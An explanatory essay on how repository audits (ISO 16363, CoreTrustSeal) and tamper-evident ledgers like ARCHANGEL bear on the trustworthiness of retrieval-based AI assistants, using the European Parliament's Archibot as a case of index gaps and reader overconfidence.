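ISO 16363 is an international standard for auditing digital repositories. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2025) is its second edition, and the text comes from CCSDS's *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024). CCSDS is a committee of space agencies, but the standard applies to every kind of digital repository and grew out of a checklist by the US National Archives and a group of research libraries. Its requirements cover three areas:

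- **Organisation:** the repository's mission, staff, money and contracts with depositors, and a plan for who takes over the collection if it closes.
- **Handling of digital objects:** how the repository receives, converts, stores and delivers them.
- **Infrastructure and security:** equipment, back-up copies, staff permissions and recovery from disasters.

The standard distinguishes between the package a depositor submits, the one the repository stores and the one a reader receives. The repository has to document how it makes each package from the one before, so that people can trace a reader's copy back to the deposit. A retrieval system has similar stages. It turns a source file into indexed passages, then puts some of those passages into a prompt.

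CCSDS treats authenticity as a matter of degree that depends on the evidence. A repository that delivers whole files needs to do little to show that its copies are faithful, but it needs to do more if it delivers the title pages of every e-book from a certain period or automatic transcripts of recordings. An assistant that combines passages from ten documents would also need to do more.

Auditors require documents and logs, not spoken assurances. They must be satisfied on every requirement, but they report on what needs improvement instead of just giving a pass or fail. Repositories have to repeat the audit regularly to stay certified. A separate standard, ISO 16919, sets rules for the auditing bodies.

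### How CoreTrustSeal certifies repositories

Most repositories that want a certificate choose a simpler scheme. *Signpost Certification*, a guide from DANS, the Dutch national archive for research data, describes CoreTrustSeal as the most widely used scheme in the world and as basic-level certification. The scheme's 16 requirements are all mandatory, carry equal weight and cover much the same three areas as ISO 16363. CoreTrustSeal revises them every three years, and the current version took effect in January 2026.

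Under CoreTrustSeal's *Application and certification process*, a repository writes a self-assessment with links to its evidence and pays 3,000 euros. Two reviewers from repositories that already hold the seal read the assessment and can send it back for changes. After at most five rounds and two years, the scheme's board accepts or declines the application. A certificate lasts three years.

CoreTrustSeal's review checks documents more than practice. The rules for 2020 to 2022 stated that it does not send an auditor to the site, and the current steps don't include a visit either. If a repository links to a policy that only two named people may change stored files, the reviewers learn that the policy exists, but not whether a former employee's account still works.

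A certified repository may also have unfinished work, since applicants can rate each requirement as "implemented" or "in progress". CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026) suggests asking for a plan and timetable where work is in progress, and calls for an explanation if nothing has changed by the next renewal. Successful applications are public, so prospective users can look up which requirements were unfinished, but some evidence will be missing because the scheme deletes attachments after approval.

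Dolinar (2025) reports that the scheme had certified 263 repositories by November 2025, but that only 133 had a valid certificate. About 50 repositories gain or renew a certificate each year, and certificates last three years, so that pace would keep roughly 150 valid. In the Asia-Pacific region, Rouchon (2025) counted 18 active certificates and 13 expired ones. An expired certificate is weak evidence of poor care, because a repository may let it lapse after closing, merging, running short of staff or deciding that the seal isn't worth the fee. Cheviron (2026) also stresses in *La certification CoreTrustSeal* that a repository without the seal may be trustworthy.

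It is harder to establish whether certification improves a repository. Cheviron argues that the self-assessment is useful even to repositories that never apply, because it makes staff examine their own procedures. That is plausible, but counting certificates can't confirm it. Comparing certified repositories with others would probably exaggerate the benefit, since well-run repositories are more likely to apply. Testing the same repositories before and after certification would be better. For example, a researcher could draw 200 stored files at random and count how many the staff can match to a depositor, a history of changes and a correct digest.

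### Whether an audit would catch a planted document

ISO 16363 covers much of what the seven archival conditions require and a little of the eighth, limited effect, but it leaves gaps that matter for an AI system.

| Condition | What ISO 16363 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Lasting identifiers, and descriptions linked to every stored object | Whether each passage keeps them |
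| Competent origin | A check on the depositor's identity | Whether the author had the authority or knowledge to write the document |
| Controlled writing | Defined staff permissions, and no single person able to alter or delete objects outside approved policy | False content from an authorised depositor |
| Authoritative version | Telling versions apart from identical copies | Which version's rules are in force |
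| Documented copying | A record of every conversion | Splitting and embedding |
| Unbroken custody | Control of all the repository's copies, and agreed terms for withdrawal | Copies in other people's indexes |
| Context at use | Tests of whether the intended readers can understand the material | Whether a model takes the context into account |
| Limited effect | Rules on who may see what | What software may do because of a retrieved text |

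The standard best protects documents that are already in the repository. It requires regular checks for changes and suggests storing digests separately from the files, so that someone who alters a file can't easily alter its digest too. It also requires a repository to show that no single person or event could change or delete an object unless an approved policy allows it, which few companies could show for a document like their travel policy.

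Protection is weaker when a document arrives. The repository must verify the depositor's identity but can decide how much proof to require. It must also check each deposit for "correctness", which it defines for itself. CCSDS accepts checks ranging from confirming that an image file is in the stated format to having a person compare the image with its description. A forger with a genuine account and a valid file could pass the simpler checks, and the repository would then protect the forgery like any other document.

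The standard treats malicious people mainly as a danger to stored files and confidential information. An annex warns that an impostor might pose as the auditor and suggests asking for a passport. The requirements for deposits don't mention a genuine depositor who submits something false. This may be reasonable for a repository whose readers are researchers who expect to judge their sources, but it is a serious gap if an assistant will repeat the contents to people who don't expect to do that.

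Security audits have a different gap. CCSDS compares its standard with ISO 17799, an information-security code that later became part of the ISO 27000 series. It finds that the code is very detailed on protecting data but doesn't cover the organisation, procedures and planning needed to keep material over the long term. For example, a company could secure the server that holds its travel policy, encrypt the files, log every access and pass a security audit while the server still holds last year's hotel limit. The company would need a separate check of which office issued the document and whether a newer one has replaced it.

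Web pages are difficult for both kinds of audit because the people who wrote them never agreed to terms of deposit. CCSDS suggests that a repository collecting web pages can still record technical details of each download and the decision, by a person or by software, that led to it. An assistant that searches the live web could keep the same record so that an investigator could see why it chose a page.

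Outdated documents also require different handling in a repository and in an assistant's index. CCSDS describes a policy of never deleting stored packages as simple and robust, because it preserves the link between every later version and the original deposit. An assistant's operator still has to remove withdrawn documents from the index, and the archive's certificate is not evidence that the operator has done so.

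### Registers that expose tampering

Readers usually have to take an archive's word that nobody has changed a document. ARCHANGEL, the British project that put records of archived content on a blockchain, tried to let them check for themselves. Collomosse, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *ARCHANGEL*, describe how its first prototype worked:

1. When a document arrives, software identifies its format and computes a digest of its contents.
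2. The software writes the digest to the shared ledger with an identifier, the date and a note of the method it used.
3. When the archive releases the document, anyone can compute the digest again and compare the two.

One intended use was for evidence from public inquiries, which the UK National Archives may keep closed for most of a century. A digest doesn't reveal the text, so archives in several countries could hold digests of one another's closed files. A government that wanted to rewrite its files unnoticed would then need the other archives to collude.

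The prototype used an exact digest, which changes if a single bit does. A faithful copy of an old word-processor file would therefore fail the check if it had been converted to a modern format. Collomosse and colleagues were working on digests of the content itself, which would tolerate harmless changes. Such a digest depends on the software that computes it, so they proposed keeping that software and recording a digest of it too.

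Operators of retrieval systems have the same problem, because extracted text never matches the digest of the original PDF. They could use the same solution and record digests of the source file, the extraction software and each resulting passage. An auditor could then rerun the software on the file and check whether it produces the same passages. This would expose a passage that somebody had altered or inserted directly into the index, without the auditor having to trust the index's own log.

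Thirteen experts from government, legal and university archives tried the prototype for an hour and then discussed it. They thought it would help archives show that their records had not changed, and suggested adding a new digest after each important processing step. They also pointed out that Britain had no legal precedent for verifying archived documents. The workshop gathered opinions and didn't test whether people could detect altered files. One of its themes was that the ledger would encourage citizens to treat the records as "ground truth", which goes too far, because a forged letter also matches the digest made from it.

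### An assistant for the European Parliament's archives

The Archives of the European Parliament offer the public an assistant called Archibot, which uses Anthropic's Claude and retrieval-augmented generation. Its documents come from a known institution and professional archivists look after them, so forged or anonymous pages should be a much smaller danger than on the open web. Because Archibot only answers questions, there are also few actions that an instruction hidden in a document could trigger.

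Finn and Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* cites a 2024 report that the archive's assistant used at most ten documents per answer, chosen from 75,000 quality-checked files. The archive had 1.5 million files available, so the assistant could not use about 95% of them.

Suppose 400 files in the archive are relevant to a question about farm subsidies. If the checked files were typical, about 20 of the 400 would be in the index and at most ten (2.5% of the 400) would reach the model. The checked files probably aren't typical, since archives digitise some kinds of material before others, and the ten documents may also be the most useful. But a reader who sees ten genuine citations can't tell whether the other 390 files agree with them.

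The index also has a gap in the years it covers. According to the instructions on Archibot's page, users were to ask about the years 1952 to 1994 and about debates from 1999 to 2004. The Parliament's inquiry into mad cow disease, in 1996 and 1997, falls between the two periods. An assistant that finds nothing about the inquiry should report that its index doesn't cover those years. If it answers that it found no evidence of an inquiry, a reader could easily conclude that there wasn't one.

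In a similar case in ISO 16363, CCSDS imagines a repository that claims to hold all of a company's e-mail but has no messages for three days. The company may have been closed on those days, or somebody may have lost the messages before depositing them. The repository can correct its description of the collection so that readers know what the repository can't vouch for. Once somebody has written such a description, an assistant could show it whenever a question concerns a gap.

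Even a complete index would contain only what the Parliament made and kept. The questions suggested to Archibot's users included "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" The Parliament's papers can show what its members thought of the treaty, but national governments negotiated it, and many of their papers are elsewhere. Finn and Khosrowi add that administrative documents often reflect what an institution wanted to show, and that digitisation can widen existing gaps, particularly for groups the archive already neglected.

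Digitisation and transcription can also remove evidence that historians use, such as a change of ink or handwriting that shows a second person edited a page. A careful archive will keep the scan, which readers can open, but the model may have received only the transcribed text.

### Confidence in the summary

Finn and Khosrowi are most concerned about how archives present these tools. On its website, the Parliament invited people to chat with the documents and announced that the archives "now speak directly to citizens". During a demonstration at the US National Archives, a pilot assistant called itself an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some staff. One person commenting on Archibot's launch praised it as "not intermediated", "not filtered" and "not opinionated", even though archivists had chosen which files to keep and check, a retriever had selected ten of them, and a model had selected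 what to mention.

A single comment can't show how common this mistake is. Finn and Khosrowi argue mainly from the tools' design, their instructions and the public reaction. They identify ways readers might go wrong but don't measure how often readers do. They also say the assistants do some things well, such as sometimes pointing out possible bias in the documents and making clear that an answer rests only on those documents. Luxembourg's national library warns users that its own assistant may give inaccurate information, but this is of limited help to people who don't know the subject well enough to spot an error.

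They consider the objection that none of this is new, since people misunderstood archives and wrote bad history long before chatbots. They reply that assistants make the problem worse because, for now, assistants are more opaque and more prone to error than human experts. The claim about errors is the weaker of the two, because it relies on research from 2023 and models have improved a great deal since then. A current model may well misquote fewer documents than a hurried student.

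Better models should help with misread scans, old-fashioned language and inaccurate references, but they can't summarise a file that isn't in the index. A more capable model might make readers more confident in an incomplete answer, because a fluent, accurate summary of the files it found gives them less reason to look for others.

An archive could find out where its assistant loses evidence. Historians would choose questions for which they already know the most important documents, then estimate

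P(evidence used correctly) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(represented correctly | retrieved)

Suppose 60% of the important documents are in the index, the retriever finds 80% of those, and the model represents 95% of the retrieved ones correctly. About 46% of the important evidence would then reach the reader intact. A perfect model would raise that to 48%, whereas indexing every important document would raise it to 76% if the retriever did equally well on the larger index. The archive should also ask each question several times in different words. Finn and Khosrowi note that two people who ask the same thing may get different answers, and that nobody has studied how much answers vary in archives.

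They recommend telling users how many documents an answer draws on and which part of the archive the assistant can search. They also suggest separating requests to find documents from requests to explain the past, and calling the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. The new name alone probably won't change how people use the output, but a line above each response might do more, such as "Based on 10 documents from the 75,000 files this assistant can search. The archive holds 1.5 million." Ten documents may be enough for someone writing a school essay, and a historian who saw that line would know to ask an archivist about the rest.
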